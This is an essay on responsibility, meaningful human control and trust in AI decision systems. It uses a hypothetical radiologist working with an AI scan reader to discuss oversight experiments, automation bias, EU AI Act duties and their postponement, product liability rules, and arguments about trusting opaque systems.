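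They also assume that meaningful control requires some causal contribution. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven seem to require less. As *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains, their theory bases control mainly on whether a system's behaviour follows its controllers' reasons, not on how much the controllers do. A scan reader that worked entirely by itself could in principle be under the meaningful control of the people who designed and deployed it, even if the radiologist's share was zero. So a low share is a reason to doubt that the operator is in charge, but someone else may still be.

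### Computed, measured and felt shares

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the formula on people. In the first experiment, 60 students at Tel Aviv University played quality inspectors in a factory. They saw one rectangle at a time and either accepted it as intact or rejected it as defective. Defective items were longer on average, but the lengths overlapped. A red or green light showed how an automated system had classified each one. Students gained a point for each correct answer, lost one for rejecting an intact item and two for accepting a defective one.

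The lengths overlapped a lot for half of the students, which made the task hard, and less for the other half. Each student did 100 trials with a system that was right 69% of the time and 100 with one that was right 87% of the time. The first 50 trials with each system were mainly for practice. Douer and Meyer computed the share an ideal participant would have and measured the share the students actually had. They also asked the students how much they had relied on the system and whether they could have done as well without it.

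| Task | System | Computed share | Measured share | Felt share (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Weaker | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Hard | Better | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Easier | Weaker | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Easier | Better | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The formula predicted behaviour fairly well except when students with the hard task used the better system. An ideal participant would have relied almost entirely on the light, but the students overestimated their own ability to judge the rectangles. They did worse than the system would have done alone, so they could have improved their scores by ignoring the rectangles and following the light. This is a problem for anyone who wants to give operators more influence as a matter of principle, because these students had almost four times the ideal share and made more mistakes as a result.

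In the second experiment, 30 students did the hard task with two systems that were equally good at telling the items apart. One was set to match the students' priorities. The other was set to miss so few defects that it flagged 99.6% of the defective items and 65% of the intact ones. The computed share was 12% with the first system and 73% with the second, and the measured share was 43% and 85%. The felt share rose from 2.3 to 4.2. A radiologist might react the same way to a system whose maker feared lawsuits and set it to flag almost everything. She would have to decide most of the flagged cases herself, even if the system was good at telling tumours from shadows.

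In both experiments, the felt share rose and fell with the measured share, but it depended more on how good students thought the system was than on how much they had actually contributed. The questions were about contribution, which people may not equate with responsibility. When students with the hard task used the better system, they put their own contribution at 2.5 out of 7, but gave an average of 4.3 to the statement that a human who uses the system remains responsible. The two questions may not be strictly comparable, so this is only weak evidence of a difference.

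The students had a large advantage over a radiologist because they learned within seconds whether each answer was right. Douer and Meyer suggest giving operators continuous feedback on their own accuracy and the system's, but in the hospital this feedback would come much later.

### Less practice for harder problems

An operator's control can also shrink after the system arrives, as the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in her 1983 article *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate a job partly because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the parts they don't know how to automate. The operator has to watch a system that nearly always works and take over when it fails, which tends to happen in unusual situations. Meanwhile, the system does the routine work that would have kept the operator in practice.

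Grote and colleagues give the crash of Air France Flight 447 as an example. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the flight computers switched to a mode that required the pilots to fly manually. The pilots could not make sense of the situation and did not react correctly. They had full authority over the aircraft but much less control, because control also requires understanding the situation.

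The radiologist still looks at every scan, so she gets some practice. If the hospital later let the system handle all the easy scans, she would see mostly difficult ones, and new radiologists might never see the thousands of healthy lungs from which their older colleagues learned what is normal. The hospital could hold regular sessions in which radiologists read ordinary scans without labels. If it didn't, and their skills declined, then under the tracing condition some of the responsibility for their later mistakes would fall on whoever decided that practice was too expensive.

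### The reply from trust

People who stress trust can reply that nobody has much control without trusting others. In an example from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, a pilot should check before a flight that the aircraft will let him do what he may have to do, or have someone inspect it for him. Either way, he relies on the skill and good will of engineers, inspectors, mechanics and office staff. If one of them failed in their duty, responsibility for an accident may trace back to that person. A pilot who trusted none of them would control only what he could verify himself, and would probably not be able to fly.

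This seems right, and it brings the two views closer together. But trust was also part of the problem in the story where the programmers counted on the commanders to make the difficult decisions and the commanders counted on the weapon. Sharing control among people who trust each other works only if someone has checked that their duties fit together.

A second reply is that a small causal share doesn't reduce the duty to check. A lifeguard at a quiet pool may go all summer without pulling anyone out. One could predict almost everything that happens there without knowing what she does, yet she has to watch the water as carefully as if she were needed every day. The radiologist's share may be 8% either because the system is excellent or because she has stopped looking. If a low share reduced her responsibility, she could protect herself from blame by neglecting her work.

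Douer and Meyer distinguish the duties of a role from a person's causal contribution, and the share they compute for that contribution could help detect neglect. If a careful radiologist with enough time would have a share of 30% but a particular radiologist has 8%, the hospital should find out whether the cause is her attitude or her schedule.

They also stress that the share is an average over many cases and cannot settle responsibility for a single past event. For single events they describe a different measure, 1/(N+1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the person's own choice made the difference. The radiologist made the final decision on the scan with the missed tumour. If she had called it suspicious, the patient would have had more tests, so N is 0 and her causal responsibility is 1. She can therefore have a share of 8% over the year and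 full causal responsibility for the one tumour she missed. Neither number reflects whether a careful radiologist could have seen the tumour, which matters more for blame than either number does.

### What an operator needs in order to disagree

A duty to check is fair only if the operator can contest what the system produces. To do this, she needs access to the reasons for its output, the authority to act on her own judgement, and enough time.

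Access to reasons includes information about how a system was trained, as well as an explanation of each label. Grote and colleagues describe research in which hospital staff tried to find out how the makers of diagnostic tools had established the correct answers in their training data, and whether this matched the staff's own practice. A radiologist would want to know whether the maker confirmed tumours by biopsy or only by another doctor's opinion, since in the second case the system may have learned that doctor's mistakes. Other physicians in the same body of research engaged seriously with such tools only after challenging the logic behind them. Seeing alternatives also helps. *Many roads lead to Rome*, an interview study with physicians, takes its title from the complaint that the AI shows only one of the roads.

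The radiologist also needs her own evidence to weigh against the system's reasons, and she has it in the scan. A bank clerk who sees only an applicant's credit score has no evidence to contest it with, even if someone has explained the score well.

Managers can undermine a user's formal authority to overrule a system by making it harder or riskier to disagree with it. If the radiologist has to write a justification whenever she overrules the system but never when she agrees with it, agreeing becomes quicker and safer. Grote and colleagues say that organisations should make sure nobody suffers for overriding a recommendation, and should encourage users to request changes when problems appear. At the hospital, somebody would have to receive those requests and be able to suspend the system on the new scanners.

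Time may be the most difficult of the three to provide. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* points out that operators often have to decide without complete information, and that gathering it would take the time the system is meant to save. They also tend to accept an automated system's output. Suppose the radiologist needs four minutes to read a scan properly and the hospital allows one. She can then read at most a quarter of the scans properly, and unless the managers choose which ones, she has to guess. If responsibility follows control, the managers who set the pace should answer for most of the tumours she misses in the rest.

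## The view that checks and enforceable duties should replace trust

Some lawyers and political theorists want institutions to rely less on trust. Blaming the hospital's managers for the pace of work does little to help the patient if no law required them to allow more time and no inspector ever asked about it. On this view, the law should give makers, hospitals and doctors definite duties, outsiders should check whether they fulfil them, and patients should be able to go to court if they don't. Such duties would protect the patient even if she trusted the wrong people or had never heard of the maker.

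### More trustworthiness instead of more trust

Onora O'Neill is probably the best-known critic of the idea that society needs more trust. In her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, and in later talks, she argued that trust is only valuable when it goes to people who deserve it. Those who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernie Madoff, for example, trusted someone who did not. She argued for more trustworthiness instead, and for evidence that lets people judge who is competent, honest and reliable in a particular matter.

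By this standard, a poster in the waiting room about "AI you can trust" is useless. A notice listing how many tumours the radiologists and the system missed last year, and on which scanners, would be much better. The maker's entire technical file would not be a substitute, because the patient couldn't assess it. O'Neill also thought people can show that they are trustworthy by making themselves vulnerable, as a shop does when it takes back goods without question. A maker that promised to pay for every tumour missed above an agreed rate would do something similar.

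O'Neill only partly supports replacing trust with checks. In the same lectures, she attacked a culture of audits and targets that took up professionals' time and could distort their work. If a hospital monitored how often its radiologists overruled the system, some might overrule it occasionally just to look independent. O'Neill wanted "intelligent accountability", which leaves room for professional judgement.

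### Designing for overseers who fail

Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, goes further and proposes building distrust into the institutions. He starts from what the sociologist Piotr Sztompka calls the "paradox of democracy": citizens can trust a government partly because elections, courts and limited terms protect them if they turn out to be wrong. Similarly, the criminologist John Braithwaite explained that a jury has twelve members instead of one partly because some jurors might be corruptible.

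Laux applies this to the people who oversee AI systems. Research suggests that they often accept a machine's bad advice and sometimes reject its good advice. Yet in one experiment he cites, people initially trusted an AI system more when told a human was in the loop. If that human can't catch the errors, the safeguard has made people's trust less warranted. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* raises the same worry about a hospital that appoints overseers for a medical AI system.

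Laux distinguishes two kinds of overseer. A *first-degree* overseer can change the decision before it takes effect, as the radiologist can. A *second-degree* overseer, such as an auditor or an appeals body, can only correct it afterwards. Either may lack the necessary skill or have the wrong incentives, and Laux proposes six principles to guard against this. At the hospital, they might look like this:

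1. Justification. Before the hospital counts its radiologists as a safeguard, it tests whether they actually catch the system's errors.
2. Periodical mandates. Auditors rotate, so that they don't go easy on a maker in the hope of being hired again.
3. Collective decisions. Several people decide difficult cases together.
4. Limited competence of institutions. No single overseer has all the power, and other bodies with similar technical skills can check its work.
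5. Justiciability and accountability. The patient can complain, appeal or sue.
6. Transparency. The hospital publishes how its oversight works and how well it performs.

Some of these principles conflict. An auditor who has to leave after three years takes away much of what she has learned about scan readers, so Laux suggests combining rotation with a minimum standard of skill. Collective decisions can also amplify group members' mistakes. The AI Act, discussed below, requires at least two people to confirm certain biometric identifications, and Laux points out that two are almost always too few to gain much from pooling their judgements.

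Laux wrote the principles mainly for public institutions and has not tested the benefits he predicts. He expects all six to improve incentives, but he is less sure about their effect on competence. This matters at the hospital, where the radiologist may have wanted to do her job well but not had the time.

In *Trustworthy AI*, Slosser, Aasa and Olsen raise a more basic objection to what they call the "police and control approach", in which a human guards against a dangerous machine. They argue that having a human in the loop does not in itself make good decisions more likely, since the human may override the machine when it is right and follow it when it is wrong. They suggest that people and machines process cases on parallel tracks, with some of the people unable to see the machine's answer. A hospital could have radiologists read one scan in twenty without seeing the system's label and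 then compare the results. This is still a form of checking, but it would expose the radiologists' mistakes as well as the system's.

### What the EU AI Act asks of makers and hospitals

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, makes oversight of "high-risk" systems a legal duty. Software that reads medical scans normally counts as high-risk because it is a medical device that an outside body has to assess before sale. The Act calls the software's maker the provider and the hospital that uses it the deployer. Articles 14 and 26 divide the work of oversight between the two roughly as follows.

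| The maker must enable overseers to | The hospital must |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and cannot do | Follow the maker's instructions for use |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
| Interpret the output correctly | Make sure that the input data it controls suit the system's purpose |
| Disregard or reverse the output | Monitor the system and report serious incidents |
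| Interrupt the system | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |

Laux describes this as a shared responsibility because the maker must build a system that people can oversee and the deployer must oversee it. The duty about input data would have been especially useful to the patient, because the hospital chose the new scanners and would have had to ask whether their images suited the system.

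The Act is vaguer about what makes oversight effective. It requires "support" for the overseer but sets no minimum time for reading a scan. *Judges-in-the-loop?* examines what the same duty would mean for judges who review every output of a decision-support system. They too would need enough time as well as formal authority.

The AI Act explicitly mentions automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite signs that it is wrong. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) criticise the Act for making providers responsible for overseers' awareness of the bias, although the bias also depends on the system's design and the setting in which people use it. They also think this duty will be difficult to enforce. Even if the maker displayed a warning on every scan and the radiologist knew all about automation bias, she might still agree with the label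 because forty more scans are waiting.

The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) applies Bainbridge's argument about lost practice to the new law. *The Human Oversight Fallacy* still considers human oversight necessary, but argues that the current idea of it rests on doubtful assumptions about human judgement and what overseers can know.

### Most of these duties have not started

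As of December 2026, neither the maker nor the hospital has to meet these oversight duties. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists separately, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

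Many systems will be exempt for longer. If a maker lawfully sells even one unit of a model before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. But makers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption spares hospitals from replacing equipment that works, but it gives makers a reason to keep an old design when a better one would bring new obligations.

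The same regulation weakened the AI literacy duty, which has applied since February 2025 and concerns staff's ability to understand and use AI systems. Makers and deployers must now support the development of this literacy but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. A hospital could therefore run a course on AI scan readers without checking whether the radiologists had learned anything.

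The duties might never apply directly to scan readers. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a reform of medical device law. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* explains that, under this proposal, AI medical devices would remain under the AI Act but would no longer have to meet its high-risk requirements, although the Commission could adopt specific rules for them later. The July regulation moved machinery out of the high-risk requirements but left medical devices under them. The reform proposal has continued separately, and RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely retained the proposal.

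Medical device law already requires makers to provide clinical evidence and monitor their products after sale, so patients have some protection while the duties are postponed. But the postponement shows a weakness in the case for replacing trust with duties, because hospitals are already using these systems, and until the duties apply, patients have to trust that hospitals are overseeing the systems properly.

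### Who pays the patient

Even when the AI Act's duties apply, they don't compensate anyone. An authority can fine a maker or hospital that breaks them, but the patient gets none of the money. She needs liability law to claim compensation.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, will help some patients. It makes clear that software, including AI systems, is a product, and it holds makers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must also consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. National laws must apply the directive to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

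An injured person still has to prove that there was a defect, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. With an opaque system this could be nearly impossible, so the directive gives her two kinds of help. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. Courts must also presume a defect in certain situations:

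- The maker fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.
- The product obviously malfunctioned in reasonably foreseeable use.
- Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

The last rule can also apply to the causal link, and makers can rebut all of these presumptions. The presumptions suit opaque systems fairly well, because a patient doesn't have to explain why a network labelled her scan "clear". They also make the AI Act's duties somewhat useful in civil cases, since a court can presume a defect when a product breaches a mandatory safety requirement. Until August 2028, however, someone suing the maker of a scan reader would usually have to point to a breach of medical device law instead.

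The directive applies to makers, importers and certain other businesses in the supply chain. It normally does not apply to a hospital that only uses a product, so the patient would have to sue the hospital under national rules on negligence or medical treatment. In 2022, the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier. Under certain conditions, courts would have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused what an AI system did. In early 2025, the Commission announced that it saw no prospect of agreement and would withdraw the proposal, which it later did. Some papers wrongly describe this proposal as adopted.

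The draft's presumption might not have helped this patient anyway. According to an analysis Laux cites, the draft did not seem to apply when a human overseer came between the AI system's output and the damage. The patient could therefore have lost the presumption because of the radiologist's signature, which was supposed to protect her.

### Protecting the person in the driving seat

The AI Act requires a person to oversee the system and be able to overrule it. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 instead makes someone sitting in the driving seat of an authorised self-driving car a "user-in-charge" while the car drives itself. The user-in-charge generally commits no offence if the car speeds or drives dangerously, which avoids the control dilemma of the Swiss Tesla case.

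The user-in-charge must still be fit to drive and must respond when the car asks them to take over. If they ignore the request, their protection ends after a set period. The protection covers only criminal offences. Under a 2018 Act, if an insured car causes a crash while driving itself, the insurer normally pays the victims and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

The Act protects the user and in return requires a company to answer for how the car drives. Regulators can fine this company or withdraw the car's authorisation, and it can be a crime to give them false safety information or withhold what they need. Authorised cars must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Special inspectors can investigate incidents to learn from them, without assigning blame. In 2025, the government said it aimed to implement the Act fully in the second half of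 2027, so it is too early to know how well these rules work.

The hospital equivalent would be to let the system read some scans by itself and hold a named company responsible for the results. That would be fairer to the radiologist, but it would work less well in medicine than in driving, because a missed tumour is not obvious at once, as a crash usually is.

### Four liability gaps at the hospital

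Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2025), in *From liability gaps to liability overlaps*, offer a way to compare these laws. They define a liability gap as a mismatch between legal liability and moral responsibility, and they describe four types. By this definition, a victim can go without compensation without there being a gap. If lightning strikes someone, usually nobody is liable, and most people accept that. It is different if a self-flying drone avoids a passenger plane and crashes into someone on the ground, because people chose to build and fly the drone.

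| Type of gap | AI Act | Product Liability Directive | A hospital rule like the British Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody is liable | Pays no compensation, though a breach may help to prove a defect | Makes the maker pay for a defect even without fault | Makes a company answer to regulators, but someone must also have to pay patients |
| The wrong person is liable | Requires support for the radiologist, but no fixed reading time | Gives the patient a claim against the maker, but doesn't protect the radiologist from other claims | Protects the radiologist from prosecution for scans the system reads alone |
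| Several parties blame each other | Divides duties between maker and hospital | Doesn't let the maker pay less for a defect because the hospital was also at fault | Names a responsible company in advance |
| Several legal regimes compete | Adds another regime, with its own starting dates | Leaves claims against the hospital to national law | Leaves the hospital's other duties under separate law |

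The directive seems most useful when nobody was careless, but it doesn't close that gap entirely. Suppose the maker truthfully stated that its system misses 4% of tumours, and the patient's tumour was one of those it missed. A court might decide that the system was not defective because she was not entitled to expect a perfect one. If everyone else was careful too, she would get no compensation. Whether this is a real gap depends on whether a missed tumour within a known error rate is more like the lightning or the drone. The drone is the better comparison because the hospital and the maker both profited from using the system.

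The new scanners make it easier for the maker and the hospital to blame each other. The maker can argue that its system was safe on the scanners it was designed for, and the hospital can reply that nobody warned it about the new ones. Disclosure would help, because an engineer's email about poor results on the new scanners could decide the case against the maker. The technician who installed them could also have had a small duty. Custers and colleagues distinguish a responsibility to report a risk from a responsibility to fix it, and the technician could have told someone that the system needed retesting even though he couldn't retest it himself.

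The radiologist remains badly protected in the EU. The directive lets the patient sue the maker, but the patient can also sue the radiologist or the hospital under national law. A radiologist who becomes the official overseer under the AI Act may look even more like the obvious person to blame. The law could then formalize what Elish calls the moral crumple zone, in which the nearest human absorbs the blame. The hospital's duties to train and support the radiologist would help her only if she could show that the hospital had neglected them.

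Custers and colleagues propose a more radical solution. Everyone involved in a complex technology would be liable unless they could prove they had no control at all, and each would pay in proportion to their control. This fits the idea of shared responsibility well, but it might be hard on the patient. Suppose a court attributed 50% of the harm to the maker, 40% to the hospital and 10% to the radiologist. The patient would have to collect from all three, and if the maker went bankrupt, she would lose half her compensation. Under joint and several liability, she could claim the full amount from the hospital and leave it to recover the rest from the others. Custers and colleagues acknowledge that suing ten parties costs more than suing one, and that their approach could discourage innovation.

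They wrote in June 2024, when they could still cite the proposed AI Liability Directive as a sign that the EU was moving toward their view. The proposal has since been withdrawn, which weakens that claim, although the revised Product Liability Directive eases the burden of proof for claims against makers.

### Do checks only move trust elsewhere?

People who defend trust can reply that checks only move it to someone else. The patient no longer has to trust the maker's advertising, but she has to trust the body that certified the system and the committees that write the technical standards. The certifying body relied partly on the maker's documents, which were based on the maker's own tests. O'Neill accepted this and argued that even elaborate measures against betrayal must in the end be backed by trust.

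European medical device law shows how long this chain of checks can get. Makers choose and pay private "notified bodies" to assess their devices. Under the amended AI Act, whose official text appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), these bodies will also assess whether AI devices meet the high-risk requirements. Team-NB, their association, has warned that they may first need a new official designation, which would add another check before they can begin. Laux's worry about auditors who want repeat business also applies to notified bodies.

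The French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone and hid this from TÜV Rheinland, the notified body that had approved its quality system. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to carry out surprise inspections or test the implants, although they had to act on signs of a problem. Later EU rules made surprise audits compulsory. The scandal supports both sides of the debate. The check failed because it relied on what the maker chose to show, but lawmakers responded with a better check.

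The reply is right that some trust will always remain, but moving that trust can still help. An auditor who doesn't need the maker's business, and can lose her licence for a false report, deserves more trust than the maker's sales staff. Some checks also need very little trust in the maker. The hospital could run the system on 500 past scans from the new scanners, all from patients whose later diagnosis it knows. It would have to trust its own records, but the result wouldn't depend on any certificate or brochure.

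A more serious objection is that enforceable duties can destroy useful trust. The system improves faster if radiologists report their own near misses to the hospital and the hospital passes the reports on to the maker. People may report less if every report could become evidence in court. The British Act's no-blame investigations are meant to reduce this problem for cars. A hospital could likewise keep reports made for learning separate from disciplinary proceedings, but a patient who needs those reports to prove her case might reasonably object.

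### What would show that duties work better

The number of certificates, training courses and audits is poor evidence, because it can rise while radiologists miss just as many tumours. Researchers would need to compare what happens to patients under different arrangements.

The EU's long transition offers one way to test whether enforceable duties help. After August 2028, some hospitals will use new scan readers that have to meet the AI Act's duties, while others will use exempt older models. If the first group misses fewer tumours, that would be some evidence for the duties, but the newer models might just be better. Researchers would therefore also have to compare how well each system reads scans without a human.

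Researchers would also need many scans. Suppose one group of hospitals misses 10% of tumours and the other misses 8%. By the usual statistical standards, they would need about 3,200 tumours in each group to have a good chance of detecting this difference. If one scan in 200 shows a tumour, that means about 640,000 scans per group. It could also take months or years to find out which tumours the hospitals had missed.

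Testing the oversight directly would be quicker. Laux, following Ben Green, wants institutions to show by experiment that human oversight works before they rely on it. Researchers could mix in old scans with confirmed tumours and label them "clear", without letting the results affect any patient's care. They could randomly assign hospitals to train radiologists about automation bias, allow more time per scan, or have an outside auditor run surprise tests and publish the results. Around 400 test scans in each group would be enough to distinguish radiologists who catch 50% of the false labels from those who catch 60%, though somewhat more would be needed because readings by the same radiologist tend to be similar. If training alone changed little but surprise tests or extra time clearly helped, the law should require those measures instead of awareness of automation bias.

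To test liability rules, researchers could instead record how many injured patients receive compensation, how long payment takes, and whether the money comes from those who could have prevented the harm. They would also have to look for useful systems that makers withdrew or never sold because of the rules, since missing the tumours those systems would have found harms patients too.

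## Whether a system that nobody can explain can be trusted

A hospital can count how many tumours its AI system misses without anyone knowing how the system reads a scan. People disagree about whether that count is enough for responsible trust. Buddeberg, for example, holds that a supervisor can take responsibility for an AI system's decisions only if she understands them. If Buddeberg is right, the imaginary radiologist could not take responsibility for the "clear" label on her patient's scan, however much the system had been tested, because she cannot explain why the system chose it.

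### Other people's minds are opaque too

Radiologists cannot fully explain their own readings either. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that people who object to opaque systems often apply a double standard. A bank clerk who turns down a loan can give reasons, but he may have decided in the first few seconds because the applicant was unshaven. People are often wrong about their own motives and invent reasons afterwards.

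Zerilli and colleagues borrow Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining behaviour by physics, by design, and by beliefs and desires. If Mary stays at home on Saturday because she overspent last week and is saving for a house, those reasons explain her evening well without any mention of her neurons. Nobody asks judges to describe their brains, and Zerilli and colleagues would ask software for the same kind of explanation that people give, an outline of what mattered most to the decision. They support a legal right to an explanation and object only to demands for more detail than people could give about themselves. One such demand came from a House of Lords committee, which wanted systems that substantially affect people's lives to give a "full and satisfactory explanation", even if this delayed the use of neural networks.

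People may apply the double standard because they overestimate how well they understand each other. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, reports that Andrea Bonezzi and his colleagues explain the demand for transparent algorithms this way.

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill divides the double standard argument into two premises and rejects it. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, it is a mistake to worry that opaque AI should be more transparent. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a higher standard for algorithms in some situations.

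The second premise seems the weaker one. A prejudiced clerk harms the customers of one branch, while one faulty system can harm patients in hundreds of hospitals, which is a reason to expect more of the system. People also have a rough idea of how other people fail, because they get tired and distracted themselves. That experience doesn't help them predict the failures of a program that recognises wolves by the snow in the picture. And a doctor who gives a reason can be held to it with the next patient. Still, the argument shows that opacity alone cannot rule out trust, since otherwise nobody could trust a doctor.

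### Trusting a process because of its record

Patients usually trust doctors because of their training and results. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, think similar evidence can justify trust in medical AI. On their view, which they call computational reliabilism, doctors may believe a system's result if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. Staff who use a system to calculate chemotherapy doses don't have to follow the calculation, but they do need grounds for thinking the system reliable. There are four main kinds:

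- Verification and validation. Developers compare the system's results with known solutions and with experimental data.
- Robustness analysis. They check whether a result reflects the important features of a case or is a by-product of how they built the model. A slightly darker copy of a scan, for example, should get the same label.
- A history of use, including the failures.
- Expert knowledge. Specialists judge whether the results make sense.

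Durán and Jongsma don't think explanations can replace this evidence. Suppose a second program produces a heatmap meant to show which parts of a scan led to the label. The radiologist sees a plausible bright patch over the lung, but she has to assume that it reflects what the first program did. If she must understand a program before she trusts it, she now needs a third program to explain the second.

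This is a good argument against treating a heatmap as proof, but it doesn't apply to a scoring rule simple enough for a nurse to work through by hand. Researchers can also test heatmaps, for instance by blanking out the bright patch to see whether the label changes, and so build a record of how reliable these explanations are. Durán and Jongsma would include transparency among the grounds for trust. At one point they call it necessary, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that reliability doesn't require it.

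A system's track record in one place may also be weaker evidence of its reliability in another. Durán and Jongsma mention that Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen.

Even a reliable result doesn't settle what a doctor should do. Suppose a system correctly reports that a premature baby has an increased risk of a dangerous infection. One cautious doctor might give antibiotics immediately, while another might wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Durán and Jongsma conclude that a system's record can justify believing its result, but not acting on it without further thought. They add that doctors can be accountable for using a system they don't fully understand, as they already are with MRI scanners.

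Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of this argument compelling in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, but they still see reasons for fear. They also discuss the gap between justified belief and justified action. Durán and Jongsma, in *Response to our reviewers*, describe reliability as necessary but not sufficient for trust. The two sides therefore disagree less than the titles suggest, because neither would let the radiologist simply copy the label into her report.

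### Reasoning and behaviour as sources of trust

A doctor can earn trust by citing respected studies for her advice or by having a long record of correct diagnoses. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi and Miller, 2020) uses this comparison to distinguish *intrinsic* trust in AI, which comes from a system's reasoning, from *extrinsic* trust, which comes from its observed behaviour.

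Intrinsic trust requires the user to understand how the system really reasons and to find that this matches her idea of good reasoning. A patient may understand a simple diagram of a medical decision, but it gives her no intrinsic trust if she doesn't know what good medical reasoning looks like. A radiologist does know, so she would gain more from seeing the system's reasoning, if someone could show it to her.

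Extrinsic trust in a system is trust in how somebody evaluated it. The evidence can come from experts, results in actual use, or test cases with known answers. The evaluation must resemble the work the system will do. The maker's trials no longer did after the hospital changed its scanners.

The two sources can overlap. Jacovi and Miller imagine a system that is right only half the time, so it seems no better than a coin toss. If an explanation shows that the system is much more accurate for some groups of people than for others, users can learn when to rely on it. But test results broken down by group would show the same thing without anyone looking inside the system.

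Jacovi and Miller also call trust warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it, which is a stricter definition than trust that rests on good evidence. Someone who trusts a system because its screens look professional has unwarranted trust, even if the system is excellent. This definition suggests an experiment in which researchers measure people's trust, make the system better or worse, and measure their trust again. If their trust doesn't change, it didn't depend on how well the system worked.

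### Humans as handlers

Wood suggests that people can learn to trust an opaque system as a dog handler learns to trust a dog. A working dog is highly trained and usually reliable, but its handler cannot know what it is thinking and knows that it may disobey. Wood proposes this approach for professionals in fields such as medicine and defence, where mistakes can kill and there may be no time to study an explanation.

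Training affects how a dog does a task as well as whether it can do it. When told to fetch, a Labrador trained for hunting runs off as fast as it can, while one trained to guide a blind person first makes sure that the person is safe. Wood thinks AI systems can differ in the same way. He also points out that owners often trust their dog more than an animal psychologist would, although the psychologist knows more about why dogs behave as they do. In his words, "the key is not transparency, but rather familiarity". Similarly, pilots sometimes feel that something is wrong with an aircraft before they can say what.

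Wood therefore wants to stop calling people the "users" of such systems. A hammer has users, who can expect it to behave the same way every time. A handler has to expect surprises and decide when it is safe to take off the leash. The handler's work continues throughout the life of the system:

1. Design. Developers can include explanations or records that help handlers understand the system, but handlers don't need to know how it works in detail.
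2. Training. Future handlers see what data the system learns from, what mistakes it makes and how engineers correct them. They also try to trick or break it.
3. Deployment. The handler judges whether the system is suitable for the situation, and stops it if the risk is too high, even when a superior wants to use it.
4. Repair. The handler helps technicians find out what went wrong, learns what they changed, and has a say in any retraining.

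The handler is responsible because allowing for the dog's possible mistakes is a central part of the job. If the dog bites the wrong person, it was the handler who decided to remove the muzzle. Wood thinks this closes the responsibility gap and also prevents some accidents, because a particular person knows in advance that they have a duty to avoid them.

Wood wants handlers to treat the system as a teammate, whether or not it is an agent, because this reminds them that it may do something they didn't intend. But they shouldn't become too attached to it. One soldier ran through gunfire to retrieve a damaged robot, which defeats the purpose of sending a robot into danger. Wood suggests pairing the handler with the program and loading it into a replaceable machine before each mission, so that the handler keeps the same teammate if the machine is lost.

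At the hospital, a handler would have spent time with the maker's engineers, feeding the system blurred scans and rare tumours to see when it failed. She could have refused to use it on the new scanners. The radiologist had neither opportunity, because the hospital bought a finished system and put it on her screen. Wood says that nobody can simply buy a trained dog and fully expect it to listen, and that the same is true of AI. By that standard, the radiologist never became a handler, and it would be unfair to hold her responsible as one.

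### Where software differs from dogs

Copies of a program share every weakness, and an error can spread through a network, whereas one dog's fear of umbrellas doesn't spread to other dogs. Wood recognises this and answers that handlers must keep networked systems under much closer control than dogs. Closer control would limit the damage from an obvious failure but does little about a rare one. Suppose 200 hospitals use the same scan reader, and each sees a certain kind of misleading scan twice a year. No single handler would notice a pattern, though there would be 400 such scans a year, so handlers would have to pool their reports. Copies do have an advantage over dogs in that the maker can correct all of them at once.

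An update that corrects a system can also suddenly make a handler's experience out of date. Wood proposes involving handlers in retraining and repair. This could work in an organisation that trains its own systems, but a maker with 200 customers can't invite a radiologist from each one whenever it changes a system. It could instead run the old and new versions on the same 10,000 scans and send radiologists the scans for which the two gave different results. If the results differed for 1%, a radiologist would have 100 scans to look through, which is a reasonable way to get to know the new version.

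A handler's gut feeling may also be wrong. Wood replies that handlers develop reliable instincts by working with a system for a long time and deliberately making it fail. He concedes in a note that familiarity may produce trust without making the system's behaviour easier to predict, and that handlers also need some technical knowledge. This concession matters because, in an experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a run of correct suggestions led radiologists to accept later wrong ones. Experience reduced this effect but did not remove it.

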